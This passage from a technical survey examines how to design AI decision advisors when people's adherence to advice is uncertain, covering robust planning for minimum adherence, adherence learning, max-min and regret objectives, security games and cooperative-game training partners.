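| Drug dose | Always medium | θ of 0.51 or more | 0.97% |
| Drug dose | Always high | θ of 0.20 or more | Almost 0 |

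The losses depend heavily on what people do when they ignore the advice. Someone who always reverts to a low dose puts very sick patients at risk of death, which no later recommendation can undo. Reverting to a high dose loses some reward but keeps the patient alive for the next recommendation. Similarly, if a person's default is never to repair, a broken machine stays broken whenever they ignore the advice.

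For the machine whose operator always waits, the loss changes fastest when the adherence level θ is between 0 and 0.20. Adherence that low is unusual but not absurd, since merchants in one field experiment overrode 71% of a tool's recommendations.

These percentages show the loss when the developer wrongly assumes θ = 1 but is right about the rewards, the transitions, the baseline and the way people mix the two policies. A developer with a rough estimate of θ would usually lose less than the table's maximum, though one who also had the wrong baseline could lose more.

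### Planning for the lowest adherence

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that a developer who knows only the range of θ and wants the best guaranteed return should plan as if θ had the lowest value in that range. In every state, following the best recommendation for that value is worth at least as much as taking the baseline action, because otherwise the developer would have recommended the baseline action there. Higher adherence therefore never lowers the recommendation's return, so its guaranteed return is its return at the lowest θ. No other recommendation does better at that θ, so none has a better guarantee.

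A developer who wants a guarantee therefore needs only a valid lower limit on adherence. The guarantee holds even if adherence varies between states and over time in the most damaging way possible, as long as it never drops below the limit.

An advisor can do worse at a higher adherence level θ than at the lowest one. In Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's own example with γ = 0.5, the corrected advice returns 0.46 at θ = 0.1 and only 0.40 at θ = 0.5, which contradicts their remark that the lowest θ is the worst case for all policies. The lowest θ is still the worst case for the recommendation designed for it. A hospital that has already bought an advisor designed for full adherence should therefore test it over the whole range of θ.

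In this example, the team loses less when the developer underestimates adherence than when the developer overestimates it. If the developer plans for θ = 0.5 and doctors follow all the advice, the team misses a gain of 0.05 at γ = 0.5, or 0.1 at γ = 0.99. If the developer plans for doctors to follow all the advice and θ is actually 0.5, the team loses 0.10 at γ = 0.5, or 24.4 at γ = 0.99.

Average adherence can't serve as the lower limit, though. If patients take half their tablets on average, some may take none, so the lower limit must be 0 to cover them, and the guarantee is then just the baseline's return.

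The baseline may also be uncertain. In the five-state example, suppose the doctor would handle the new treatment correctly at least 80% of the time without help. Recommending it is then worthwhile even at half adherence with γ = 0.5. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show that a developer who knows the adherence level θ can plan for the worst baseline in a set, provided that the set allows mixtures and that the person's possible behavior in one state doesn't limit their behavior in another. The computation is efficient if linear or similar constraints describe the set.

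The condition that behavior in each state be treated separately is restrictive. A hospital may know that each doctor either doses low everywhere or doses high everywhere. To meet the condition, the developer must also plan for a doctor who doses low where that is dangerous and high where that is wasteful, even though no such doctor exists. But linking behavior across states can make the problem much harder. For example, if a person will change their practice in at most k states, even approximating the worst choice of those states is computationally hard.

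### What people do instead of following

In Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's model, a person who rejects the advice does what they would have done without it. *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) instead assumes that a person who rejects the advice always takes a different action from the one recommended. The difference can be large. Suppose a driver would brake 90% of the time in some situation without advice, an assistant correctly recommends braking, and adherence is 70%. The driver then brakes 97% of the time (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.9) in the first model but 70% of the time in the second, where the correct advice has made things worse.

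The guarantee that good advice never does worse than the baseline depends on the first formula. Under the second, recommending what people already do can change their behavior, so the advisor can preserve the baseline only by giving no advice. Chen and colleagues therefore give the advisor an explicit option to defer. "70% adherence" also means different things in the two formulas, so a figure estimated for one can mislead a developer who uses the other.

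The approach of Ma and colleagues needs neither formula, but it requires data on how people respond to each recommendation.

People may also depart from both the advice and their old practice. In *Improving Human Sequential Decision-Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2021), people playing a game combined short tips with their own experience to discover further strategies. Such deviations can make the team perform better than the model predicts.

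Advice may also make the baseline worse over time. Blaettchen and Sinchaisri point out in *Designing Algorithmic Advice for Learning in Sequential Decision Making* that when a system makes a task easy, people may get less of the practice that builds skill. A baseline measured before deployment would then overstate how well people perform when they don't follow the advice.

### Learning adherence while giving advice

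An advisor can estimate θ from what people do instead of guessing it. Chen and colleagues' algorithm first plans on the most optimistic assumption, that people follow all advice. After each episode, it updates its estimate to the highest θ still compatible with the data. They assume that the advisor already knows the environment and the person's usual policy. Under that assumption, the number of episodes in which the advice is more than ε below the best possible is at most of order H²S²A/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors, where H is the number of steps per episode, S the number of states and A the number of actions. The bound for a comparable general-purpose method is H times larger.

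Optimistic planning, which assumes the highest plausible θ, is the opposite of the robust rule. In the five-state example, a robust planner with a lower limit of 0.5 recommends the usual treatment. The doctor would choose it anyway, so the choice doesn't show whether the doctor followed the advice, and the estimate of θ never improves. An optimistic planner recommends the new treatment and soon learns how often the doctor complies. If the doctor complies half the time, each trial at γ = 0.5 returns 0.40 instead of 0.50. That loss may be acceptable in a video game but not with patients.

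The optimistic method assumes that higher adherence never worsens the best advisor's results. Under Chen and colleagues' formula, this holds if recommending an action makes a person at least as likely to take it as they were before the recommendation. It can fail for contrary people, because an advisor could steer them by recommending the opposite of the intended action, and this stops working once they become more compliant.

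Chen and colleagues test their methods on a version of the game Flappy Bird, in which a bird crosses a 7-by-20 grid, collecting stars and avoiding walls. One simulated player chases stars and the other avoids walls. Both follow most advice with probability 0.9, but follow advice to jump two cells with probability 0.7. The specialized algorithm lost less reward while learning than a leading general-purpose one. In a second version, the advisor starts with no information about the game or the player and incurs a small penalty for each piece of advice. It learned to give advice mainly in the parts of the course where the player was weak. The theory requires that players' habits and adherence stay fixed, and those of the simulated players did.

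Dieckow and Murena (2026), in *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, make no assumption about why users deviate and learn both the acceptance rate and what users do otherwise. Their motivating example is even simpler than the five-state one. Going left at the start earns a safe 0.5. Going right leads to a second choice, where right earns 1 and left loses 1. An inexperienced user goes left at the start and would choose at random at the second step. If the user accepts suggestions with probability α, an assistant that suggests the best path yields

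α² + (1 − α)/2

This is more than the user earns alone (0.5) only if α is above 0.5. Its lowest value is 0.4375, at α = 0.25.

The assistant starts with a range of possible users, each with their own acceptance rate and policy. At every step it samples several of these users, works out the best advice policy for each, averages those policies, and draws a suggestion at random from the average. It then uses the real user's action to update the probability of each possible user. An action that matches the suggestion counts partly as acceptance and partly as something the user might have done anyway.

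In the grid-world tests, simulated users try to reach a target but are drawn to some landmarks and repelled by others. In an environment with strongly repellent zones and an acceptance probability of at most 0.3, the learning assistant clearly beat one that suggested the best path for the task, and matched one that had an exact model of the user. Its performance fell most when it greatly overestimated acceptance, which agrees with the uneven losses in the five-state example. When the user acted at random, contrary to the assistant's model, the assistant did about as well as the one that suggested the best path.

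Dieckow and Murena did not model why users deviate from advice, but they still made assumptions about how users do so. A user who rejects a suggestion reverts to a policy of their own, and the method needs a formula with adjustable parameters for that policy. The method also assumes that the acceptance rate stays constant. In one experiment, however, they let acceptance decay over time and allowed the assistant to stay silent, and the assistant saved its suggestions for critical states.

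### When advice changes adherence

If following bad advice makes people less willing to follow the next piece, θ depends partly on the advisor's choices. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet expected modeling this to be intractable for complex problems, and warned that any rule for how adherence changes could itself be wrong. Their robust guarantee still holds if adherence reacts to the advice, because its proof works one step at a time and requires only a lower limit on adherence. But adherence must not fall below that limit, even after a run of bad outcomes. The robust plan also does not account for any chance to raise adherence.

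Newer models make the problem manageable by summarizing the person's willingness in a few numbers. *Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions* (Pulick, Carpenter and colleagues, 2026) studies health apps that recommend at most one treatment a day. In its model, a single number, the patient's engagement, determines how likely they are to comply. Engagement partly carries over from day to day. Receiving a recommendation can change it, for instance by burdening the patient, and so can complying, which may tire the patient or build a habit.

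An example with invented values shows how this can mislead a developer. Suppose engagement x starts at 0 and the patient complies with probability 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which is initially one half. Each day, 90% of engagement carries over, a request lowers it by 0.2, and complying raises it by 0.3. If we replace random choices with their averages, an app that asks every day ends up with about 20% adherence, and one that asks every other day ends up with about 41% on the days it asks. Both get roughly one completed treatment every five days. A developer who measured 20% adherence and assumed it was fixed would wrongly expect that asking half as often would halve the number of treatments.

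Pulick and colleagues prove that their learning algorithm's average daily shortfall from the best policy shrinks towards zero over time, assuming daily check-ins reveal the patient's engagement. They tested it on synthetic patients based on data from a trial about sitting less at work. In the worst cases, its losses were a third to a half of the next-best method's. For some types of patient, simple rules that didn't account for the future did well enough.

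*Personalized and Trust-Aware Health Recommendation Policies for a Construction Workplace* (2026) compares a simulated advisor that plans two steps ahead with one trained for the long run. In one case, both advisors raised trust and health at first. Trust and health then declined under the two-step advisor, while the long-run advisor kept trust high and continued to improve health. The size of the difference depended on the starting point. In one other case, the two-step advisor eventually recovered part of the lost health.

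Planning ahead can matter even when the developer has the right user model. In *Learning and Dynamic Route Recommendation Under Unknown Traveler Compliance and Road Conditions*, Guo, Shen and colleagues (2026; a different Guo from the one who studies reliance) simulate an evacuation on part of the highway network of Eastern Massachusetts. Travelers follow the recommended route or revert to a default one, and all four default routes share a link that an incident can slow down. Compliance depends on the extra travel time, the congestion, how familiar the route is, and how well recent recommendations turned out. With the simulation's values, if the recommended route is unfamiliar but uncongested and as fast as the default, 45% of travelers take it when none of the recent advice was good and 69% when all of it was.

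A policy trained to plan over the whole evacuation had lower costs, on average and in the worst cases, than rules that optimized only the current departures, even when those rules used an exact model of compliance. Updating beliefs about travelers and the record of past advice during the evacuation also reduced costs, whether the initial beliefs were accurate, biased or vague. However, even when the planner's initial beliefs were biased, Guo and colleagues had trained it on simulated travelers who behaved exactly like those in the test.

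## Objectives that protect against a range of possible users

A developer who doubts the user model can train the advisor for many possible users instead of one. To do this, the developer needs an uncertainty set, which is the collection of user models (or mixtures of users) that the advisor should handle, and an objective that combines the advisor's results across that set into one score.

### Five objectives

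Write V(A, u) for the team utility of advisor A with user u, and w(u) for the estimated share of users who behave like u. The simplest objective is the average over the population:

maximize the sum over u of w(u) × V(A, u)

This suits a developer who knows the shares and cares only about the total. The max-min objective ignores the shares and ranks each advisor by its worst result:

maximize the minimum over u of V(A, u)

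Abraham Wald studied this criterion in 1950. As *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) recounts, Leonard Savage criticized its pessimism a year later in a review of Wald's book and proposed minimax regret instead. Regret is the shortfall from the best choice for a given user:

minimize the maximum over u of [V*(u) − V(A, u)]

Here V*(u) is the highest value that any candidate advisor reaches with user u. If every advisor does equally badly with some user, that user can determine the max-min score, but every advisor has zero regret with that user.

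Two more objectives lie between the average and max-min. The first averages V(A, u) over only the worst-served share s of users, such as the worst-served fifth. It equals the ordinary average when s = 1 and approaches max-min as s shrinks. This measure is known in finance as conditional value-at-risk, and Pulick and colleagues used it to compare the regret of treatment algorithms.

The distributionally robust objective keeps the estimated shares but allows them to be somewhat wrong:

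maximize the minimum, over all mixtures w′ within distance δ of w, of the sum over u of w′(u) × V(A, u)

A convenient measure of the distance between two mixtures of user types is the share of users who would have to change type to turn one into the other. If that distance can be at most δ, the objective is again the average when δ = 0 and max-min when δ = 1.

### The two advisors under each objective

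In the earlier two-advisor example, if users accept a share q of the low-confidence advice, advisor 1 yields 0.50 − 0.02q and advisor 2 yields 0.65 − 0.25q. Suppose the developer knows only that q is between 0 and 1. Both advisors do worst at q = 1, where advisor 1 yields 0.48 and advisor 2 yields 0.40, so advisor 1 is the max-min choice. Advisor 1's largest regret is 0.15, at q = 0, and advisor 2's is 0.08, at q = 1, so advisor 2 is the minimax-regret choice.

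The other objectives need an estimate of the user population. Suppose 80% of users behave as assumed (q = 0) and 20% accept everything (q = 1).

| Score | Advisor 1 | Advisor 2 | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average | 0.496 | 0.60 | Advisor 2 |
| Worst result | 0.48 | 0.40 | Advisor 1 |
| Largest regret (lower is better) | 0.15 | 0.08 | Advisor 2 |
| Average over the worst-served 20% | 0.48 | 0.40 | Advisor 1 |
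| Average over the worst-served 50% | 0.492 | 0.55 | Advisor 2 |
| Worst average if the mixture shifts by up to 10 points | 0.494 | 0.575 | Advisor 2 |

Under the distributionally robust objective, advisor 2 scores higher until the allowed shift in the mixture reaches about 45 percentage points, at which point up to 65% of users might accept everything. Under the worst-served average, advisor 2 scores higher until s falls below about 0.307. The two thresholds are equivalent, because averaging over the worst-served share s gives the same score as letting any type's share grow by a factor of up to 1/s. At s = 0.307 the factor is 3.26, which raises the share of users who accept everything from 20% to 65%.

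The choice of advisor can depend more on the uncertainty set than on the objective. If the set also includes the overconfident user from the same example, advisor 1 yields 0.10 with that user and advisor 2 yields 0.45. Max-min now selects advisor 2, whose worst result is still 0.40. A developer can therefore change which advisor max-min selects by including or omitting one type of user.

### Training step by step

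A developer with two candidate advisors can compare their scores, but training an advisor from scratch requires a procedure. The clearest one comes from research on ad hoc teamwork, in which an agent must cooperate with partners it has never met. In *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025) train such an agent while changing how often it meets each partner.

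To adapt their method to an advisor, the developer would first sample a collection of user models, each with its own acceptance rule, skill and cost of effort, and weight them equally. In each round, the developer computes the current advisor's team utility with each user model on the training cases. The developer then shifts weight to the users with the lowest utility under max-min, or to those with the highest regret under minimax regret. Finally, the developer adjusts the advisor slightly to raise the weighted average utility and starts the next round.

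The distributionally robust version lets the weights move only within distance δ of the estimated mixture. Villin and colleagues mention this option but allow any mixture in their own work. To optimize the worst-served average, the developer would train each round on the share s of users with the lowest scores.

The two-advisor example shows how the weights behave. The developer starts with equal weights on the assumed user and the user who accepts everything. In each round, the developer picks the better advisor for the current weights, then shifts weight between the users by half the difference in their scores. Under max-min, the developer first picks advisor 2, which has a utility of 0.65 for the assumed user and 0.40 for the accept-everything user. The weight on the accept-everything user rises to 0.625 and then to 0.75. Advisor 1 is better once that weight exceeds 0.65. Its utilities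 of 0.50 and 0.48 continue to raise the weight, so the developer never goes back to advisor 2.

Under minimax regret, advisor 2's regrets are 0 and 0.08, so the weight on the accept-everything user rises by 0.04 a round until it passes 0.65. The process then switches to advisor 1, whose regrets of 0.15 and 0 lower the weight by 0.075, and the process returns to advisor 2. It keeps switching and uses advisor 2 in about 65% of rounds. Villin and colleagues' algorithm returns the policy from a randomly chosen round, so it chooses advisor 2 with a probability of about 65%. This lowers the largest expected regret from 0.08 to 0.05.

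Regret training takes a lot of computation because the developer must first find the best advisor for every user model. Villin and colleagues used 10 million steps of simulated play to estimate each best response, and up to 40 million to train the agent itself. They also drew partners at random with 5% probability, because an agent that stops meeting some partners no longer has up-to-date scores for them.

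Training for several users can also make it easier to start from an untrained classifier. For a user who accepts every recommendation, team utility depends on the advisor in every case, so giving this user even a small weight removes the flat region in Bansal and colleagues' loss.

The average objective needs no reweighting between rounds. In the model of Amin and colleagues, users are open to advice only when their self-confidence is below a threshold, which may vary from decision to decision. A developer who knows the distribution of thresholds can average the loss on those cases by weighting each training case by the probability that the user's confidence falls below the threshold. With thresholds spread evenly between 0.6 and 0.8, a case on which the user is 65% confident gets a weight of 0.75, and one on which the user is 90% confident gets a weight of zero.

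No sample of user models will contain every real user, but Villin and colleagues prove a guarantee for partners close to the sampled ones. Suppose that in every situation a real partner's action probabilities differ from those of some training partner by less than ε in total. Over T steps with rewards of at most R, the worst-case utility of the max-min policy then falls by less than εT²R/2. This bound is εR/2 for a single decision and grows with the square of the number of steps. Average utility has no similar guarantee, because all the real partners might resemble the worst training partner.

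### Choosing the uncertainty set from data

Suppose users in a pilot study accepted 20 of 100 low-confidence recommendations. If everyone accepts at the same rate, a standard 95% confidence interval for q runs from 0.13 to 0.29. Over this range, advisor 2 yields at least 0.58 and advisor 1 at least 0.49. Advisor 2 is therefore the max-min choice, whereas advisor 1 was the choice when q could take any value.

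Ma and colleagues choose their final recommendation in a similar way. Their algorithm uses logged responses to calculate an interval for the value of each recommendation it tries. It explores optimistically, querying the recommendation whose interval has the highest upper end, but at the end it returns the one with the highest lower end it has recorded. The random noise added to protect the privacy of the records widens the intervals.

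The pilot study leaves open whether all 100 users accept low-confidence advice a fifth of the time, or 20 always accept it and 80 never do. Advisor 2 averages 0.60 in either case, but in the second, the 20 users who always accept low-confidence advice get only 0.40. The developer needs several decisions from each person to tell these populations apart, because recording one decision per person isn't enough, however many people take part.

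More data about one person reduces the uncertainty about that person but does not reduce the real variation among people. The distinction also affects which risks matter to a hospital. If 20% of its doctors accept everything, advisor 2's average is predictably 0.60, though some doctors are poorly served. If there is instead a 20% chance that all the doctors accept everything, the expected result is still 0.60, but the whole hospital may end up at 0.40. A hospital that cares only about its total results needs protection against such shared errors, but not against differences between doctors that average out.

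The size of δ should account for both sampling error and changes in the mixture of users between hospitals. If the developer correctly identified 20 of 100 randomly chosen users as accepting everything, sampling error in that share is about eight percentage points, far less than the 45 needed to reverse the choice. The mixture may also change when the advisor moves to a new hospital, and the developer cannot estimate that change from a pilot study at the old one. Past differences between sites are a better guide. If the share of users who accept everything ranged from 10% to 35% across earlier hospitals, a δ of 0.15 around an estimate of 20% would cover all of them.

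Even unlimited data may not remove the need for protection. *Learning Against Nature* (2026) shows that a decision-maker who learns from data without knowing the process that generates them still has some regret in the worst case, even with an infinite sample.

### What typical users give up

The main objection to worst-case planning is that it gives typical users worse results in order to protect unusual ones. In the population where 20% of users accept everything, choosing advisor 1 gains 0.08 for each of those users but loses 0.15 for each of the others, so the average falls from 0.60 to 0.496.

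Max-min becomes more extreme if the developer can also choose to offer no advice. Without advice, a user who never errs solves every case and gets 0.50, which is better than the worst result of either advisor. The max-min choice is therefore to switch the system off, much as planning for an adherence level of zero left only the baseline's return.

Minimax regret avoids this outcome. Switching the system off has a regret of 0.15 with the assumed user, whereas advisor 2's largest regret is 0.10, so the developer keeps advisor 2. *Learning Against Nature* also uses regret because max-min leads to trivial answers, in which the decision-maker ignores data that could be very informative. A drawback of regret is that it depends on which other options are available. Advisor 2's largest regret rose from 0.08 to 0.10 when switching off became an option, although neither the advisor nor its users changed.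 Adding a new candidate can therefore sometimes reverse the choice between two old ones.

Personalization is another way to avoid making typical users worse off. If the developer could give advisor 1 to the users who accept everything and advisor 2 to everyone else, the average would rise from 0.60 to 0.616. The gain is small because few users need advisor 1, and it disappears if the developer misclassifies about 12% of each group. It would be larger if the groups needed very different advice. Wolczynski and colleagues take this idea further by modeling how each individual accepts advice.

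A system can also adapt to a person whose behavior changes. Mou and Wynn (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, study systems that decide which cases to hand to a human expert. Most such systems treat the expert's reliability as fixed, although people get tired. Mou and Wynn's system uses the expert's recent results when deciding who should handle the next case. In tests on image classification, medical diagnosis and hate speech detection, it adapted better than earlier methods to several patterns of changing reliability. This helps when the system is wrong about the expert's skill, but it does not address whether people follow advice, because the system assigns the decision itself.

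The developer can also shrink the uncertainty set to plausible users. Imperfectly rational people still tend to avoid very bad choices, so the set might consist of all users whose choices are nearly optimal.

### Near-optimal choices in security games

Security games provide the best test with real people of objectives that protect against a range of possible users. A defender with too few guards to cover every target commits to a random patrol schedule, and an attacker observes it before choosing a target. Los Angeles International Airport began scheduling security personnel with such a model in 2007. The algorithm assumed that attackers always choose the best target for themselves and break ties in the defender's favor.

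*Robust solutions to Stackelberg games* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2010) replaces this assumption with two others. First, the attacker may choose any target whose expected payoff is within ε of the best one, and the defender plans for whichever of these is worst for the defender. Second, the attacker's beliefs about the patrols may be biased toward an even spread over all targets, which has a weight of α, between 0 and 1, in those beliefs.

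With ε = 0 and α = 0, the method reduces to the old algorithm. If ε is large enough to include every target, the method becomes max-min. Pita and colleagues wanted a strategy that clearly differed from both, so they set ε to 2.5 in games with payoffs between −10 and 10, which left three or four plausible targets out of eight. They left a more precise way of choosing ε to future work.

They tested the strategies in a game where three pirates guard eight doors and the participant tries to steal treasure from behind one of them. Participants saw zero, five or 20 earlier rounds of the pirates' patrols, or the exact probability of a guard at each door. Participants started with $8 and won or lost 15 cents a point. Across all experiments, 218 people played 2,960 games, with 40 people in each setting.

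In the first of four payoff tables, when participants knew the exact probabilities, a robust strategy averaged −0.33 points for the pirates and the perfect-rationality strategy averaged −2.19. Only 12.5% of participants attacked the door the perfect-rationality strategy predicted. Under the robust strategy, 95% chose one of the doors it was designed to handle.

The max-min strategy, which planned for every possible choice, was too cautious. It spread the guards so that the pirates' expected loss was between 1 and 1.63 points at every door. The robust strategy left an expected loss of 5 points at one door and 3.32 at another, but limited the loss to 0.30 at five of the other six doors, where most participants attacked.

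The results depended on the payoffs and on tuning. Pita and colleagues designed three of the four payoff tables so that small deviations from rational play would hurt the defender. In the third table, where the harm was mildest, the strategy that assumes a perfectly rational attacker significantly beat all the others when participants knew the exact probabilities. A robust strategy with a different α later did slightly better, averaging −1.35 against −1.50 with 40 new participants. In the fourth table, the players' interests were exactly opposed, so any mistake by the attacker helped the defender, and protecting against near-optimal choices made no difference.

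Even the score of −0.33 came from a setting that Pita and colleagues had expected to do poorly. They had assumed α should be 0 for participants who knew the exact probabilities, but the strategy with α = 0.37 did better. Further tests suggested that intermediate values worked best in the three tables where deviations were harmful. So an uncertainty set that seems reasonable beforehand may still need testing with people.

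In the two-advisor example, the near-optimal set gives a much less pessimistic answer than allowing any q. Suppose users may take any action whose expected value in a given case is within ε of the best. Accepting advisor 2's 50% advice loses 0.50 and rejecting its 90% advice loses 0.30, so when ε is below 0.30 a user does neither, and the result with advisor 2 stays at 0.65. Accepting advisor 1's advice loses only 0.02. Max-min selects advisor 2 when ε is below 0.50. But this set excludes the user who accepts everything and the overconfident user, so it offers no protection if such users are common.

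Users of an advisor also have different goals from attackers. A doctor generally wants the same outcome as the hospital, whereas an attacker may have reasons to do what hurts the defender most. Planning for the most harmful near-optimal choice is therefore more cautious for an advisor than for airport security.

### Training partners in cooperative games

Cooperative games, in which the agent and its partners share at least part of their goals, are closer to an advisor's situation. Villin and colleagues compared objectives in a three-round prisoner's dilemma. In each round, the two players earn 4 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other player earns nothing. The agent trained with nine fixed strategies, such as always defecting or copying the partner's last move.

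| Training objective | Average score | Score with the worst partner | Largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average over partners | 8.54 | 2.00 | 4.97 |
| Max-min | 7.69 | 3.00 | 9.00 |
| Minimax regret | 8.23 | 2.26 | 3.79 |

Each objective did best on its own measure, but max-min training ended up concentrating only on the worst partner, who always defects, so the agent never learned what to do with someone willing to cooperate. Its largest regret was 9.00, compared with 5.50 for an agent that moved at random. Villin and colleagues observe that another policy could have had the same worst result and done better with every other partner. An advisor trained mostly for people who accept everything could similarly fail to learn when careful users need help.

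On 512 new partners similar to the training ones, the max-min agent had the highest average score, 8.34, compared with 8.07 for the agent trained on the average and 7.96 for the regret agent. Its worst score stayed at 3.00. The theoretical guarantee would have allowed a drop of up to 11.25 points, in a game where a player can earn at most 15.

They then tested the agents in a kitchen game in which two cooks earn 20 points each for every soup they deliver. With new partners, the max-min agent averaged 195.7 points, the regret agent 172.2, and the agent trained on the plain average 151.4. With their worst partners, the three agents scored 66.0, 65.1 and 33.6, respectively.

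The max-min agent also had the best average with the training partners, 266.9 against 209.7 for the agent trained to maximize that average. The second agent must have stopped short of its optimum, because otherwise no other agent could have beaten its average. Villin and colleagues suggest that shifting weight between partners worked like a curriculum and sped up learning, so some of the benefit with new partners may come from easier training rather than a better objective. They also suspect that the regret agent fell behind partly because the estimates of the best responses were too rough.

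A developer can generate difficult partners during training instead of starting with a fixed set. *ROTATE* (Wang, Nativi and colleagues, 2025) alternates between creating a partner with whom the agent has high regret and training the agent with all the partners created so far. Without restrictions, this method produces partners that sabotage the agent, because a partner can raise the agent's regret by making good results impossible in situations that only this agent gets into.

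Among users of advice, the equivalent of a saboteur is someone who accepts a recommendation exactly when it is wrong. Advisor 1 yields 0.11 with this user, advisor 2 yields 0.05, and silence yields 0.50. If the uncertainty set includes this user, even minimax regret selects silence. Requiring that users do well with at least one advisor does not exclude this user, who does fine with a silent one.

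Wang and colleagues require partners to be competent in all the situations that arise during training, including those the agent causes. Their objective adds a bonus based on how well the partner would do from each situation if paired with its ideal teammate. In a small test game with an explicit sabotage move, partners generated without this requirement chose sabotage with near certainty in over a third of the 341 possible situations, while partners generated with it almost never did.

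Wang and colleagues' agent had the highest average score on five of six benchmark tasks, each with 9 to 13 unseen partners. On the sixth, a kitchen where each cook can work alone, the best agent was one trained with partners that minimized its score. That approach did worst on two tasks that require coordination to score well. The bonus for competence worked best at intermediate values, since the agent learned less from partners that were too cooperative.

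The agent also practiced with all earlier partners equally often instead of concentrating on the worst. Wang and colleagues argue that some regret is unavoidable and that training on it does not help. Suppose two agents must pick different objects at the same moment. If one possible partner always takes the first object and another always takes the second, no agent can succeed with both. An advisor would face the same problem if two kinds of user needed opposite advice and it could not tell them apart.

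### Protective objectives for advisors

As of late 2026, little published work applies these objectives to AI advisors whose users may differ from the assumed model. The rule of planning for the lowest adherence level is one of the few max-min results about advice. Amin and colleagues average over users' confidence thresholds, but do not protect against errors in the assumed distribution of those thresholds. In their image-recognition simulation, team accuracy was 70.9% with an advisor trained for team performance and 69.1% with one trained for its own accuracy.

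Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, study a similar problem from the user's side. A person combines their own estimate with an AI's forecast without knowing how closely the forecast tracks the truth. The person wants a rule for combining the two that never does worse than ignoring the AI, for any AI quality in the uncertainty set, and sometimes does better. If the person knew the AI's quality, any new information in the forecast would help.

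Under uncertainty, the person needs to know more. Such a rule exists if the forecast is known to have at least some minimum positive covariance with the truth and its errors are not positively correlated with the person's own. If the errors are positively correlated, their covariance must be below that minimum multiplied by the share of variance in the person's estimates that is noise. If that share is a quarter, for instance, the covariance of the errors must be less than a quarter of the minimum. This condition is harder to meet when the person is more accurate, because less of the variance in their estimates is noise.

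Byun and Wilder found that errors in human and language-model predictions were positively correlated on forecasting and social science benchmarks. Prompts such as asking the model to focus on factors that others may have missed reduced the correlation but did not reliably remove it. Byun and Wilder suggest training models to provide information that people lack, which would also make safe rules easier to find. Their analysis assumes that the person works out the right rule and follows it, so it does not cover people who handle the advice differently.

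## Methods that assume less about how users respond

An uncertainty set protects performance only for the users it contains, so the developer still has to describe how each of them behaves. Some newer methods replace much of this description with records of decisions people have already made. Others restrict the advisor so that fewer kinds of user behavior affect the result.

### Potential decisions

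McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, borrow an idea from causal inference, where researchers compare what happens to a patient who takes a drug with what would have happened without it. In their main example, a company's algorithm advises a manager on job applicants. The algorithm can recommend hiring, recommend rejection, or make no recommendation. The manager has a potential decision for each of these three cases, but the company sees only the one the manager actually makes.

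| Response type | After "reject" | After silence | After "hire" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ignore | Same as after silence | Hire or reject | Same as after silence |
| Comply | Reject | Hire or reject | Hire |
| Defy | Hire | Hire or reject | Reject |
| Change | Opposite of after silence | Hire or reject | Opposite of after silence |

McLaughlin and Spiess then assume monotonicity, which means that a recommendation can move a decision towards the recommended option but never away from it. This rules out defying and changing. The assumption restricts advisors as much as people. For instance, if an algorithm made recommendations only about bad candidates, a manager might sensibly treat any recommendation as a bad sign.

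Under monotonicity, two facts describe the manager's behavior on each case: what the manager does after silence, called the active decision, and whether the manager complies. The expected loss then splits into two parts:

expected loss = loss from the recommended decision, on cases where the advisor speaks and the manager complies + loss from the active decision, on all other cases

Compliance can depend on things that only the manager knows, so the best recommendation can differ from the best decision. Suppose a group of applicants look alike to the algorithm, and 60% of them are good. Two-thirds of the good applicants have excellent references, which aren't in the algorithm's data, and the manager hires them regardless of the recommendation. The manager follows the recommendation for everyone else. If the algorithm recommends hiring, the manager hires everyone, and 40% of the decisions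 are wrong. If it recommends rejection, the manager still hires the applicants with excellent references and wrongly rejects only the other good applicants, so 20% of the decisions are wrong. Recommending rejection therefore leads to fewer mistakes, even though most of these applicants are good.

### Learning from unassisted mistakes

A company that has never used an advisor has no data on compliance. McLaughlin and Spiess derive a rule that needs only records of applicants' characteristics, the manager's unassisted decisions, and how good the applicants were. The records of applicant quality may be hard to get, since companies seldom find out how well the people they rejected would have performed.

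Consider applicants of one type whom the manager would hire without advice. Let m be the share of these hires that are mistakes, B the cost of hiring a bad worker, and G the cost of missing a good one. Recommending rejection prevents some mistakes and causes others:

gain = m × (compliance rate on mistaken hires) × B − (1 − m) × (compliance rate on correct hires) × G

The rule needs an assumption about the two compliance rates. McLaughlin and Spiess assume that the rate is at least κ times as high on cases the manager would have got wrong as on cases the manager would have got right. The gain then cannot be negative if

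m ≥ G / (G + κB)

The rule recommends rejection when m reaches this level and uses the mirror-image test to decide when to recommend hiring. If neither test is met, it makes no recommendation, and if both are, it makes the one with the larger guaranteed gain. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that this is the max-min choice over all behavior consistent with the records and their assumptions.

With equal costs, the advisor can give advice only if m is at least two-thirds when κ = 0.5, one half when κ = 1, and one third when κ = 2. At κ = 0, it can give advice only if every unassisted decision of that kind was a mistake. In the hiring experiment's records, for example, 43% of the hires of one applicant type were mistakes, so the rule gives no advice about that type at κ = 1 but recommends rejection once κ exceeds about 1.3.

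People who are unsure probably make more mistakes and also follow more advice, which would put κ above 1. But someone who is most stubborn when wrong has a κ below 1. It is impossible to tell from records of unassisted decisions which kind of person the manager is. McLaughlin and Spiess acknowledge that they could not have told from such records alone which of their candidate algorithms would work better.

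They also assume that people who would otherwise make a mistake have some minimum chance of following the advice. A second assumption is that when the advisor is silent or ignored, people's decisions are on average no worse than they would be without an advisor. This second assumption fails if a manager starts skimming applications because the algorithm has "already looked at them".

The rule also counts only wrong decisions, not effort. In the two-advisor example, the assumed user never errs, so there are no mistakes to learn from and the rule never produces advice. The team gets 0.50 instead of the 0.65 it would get with advisor 2, which helps only by saving effort.

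### Why behavior depends on the whole advisor

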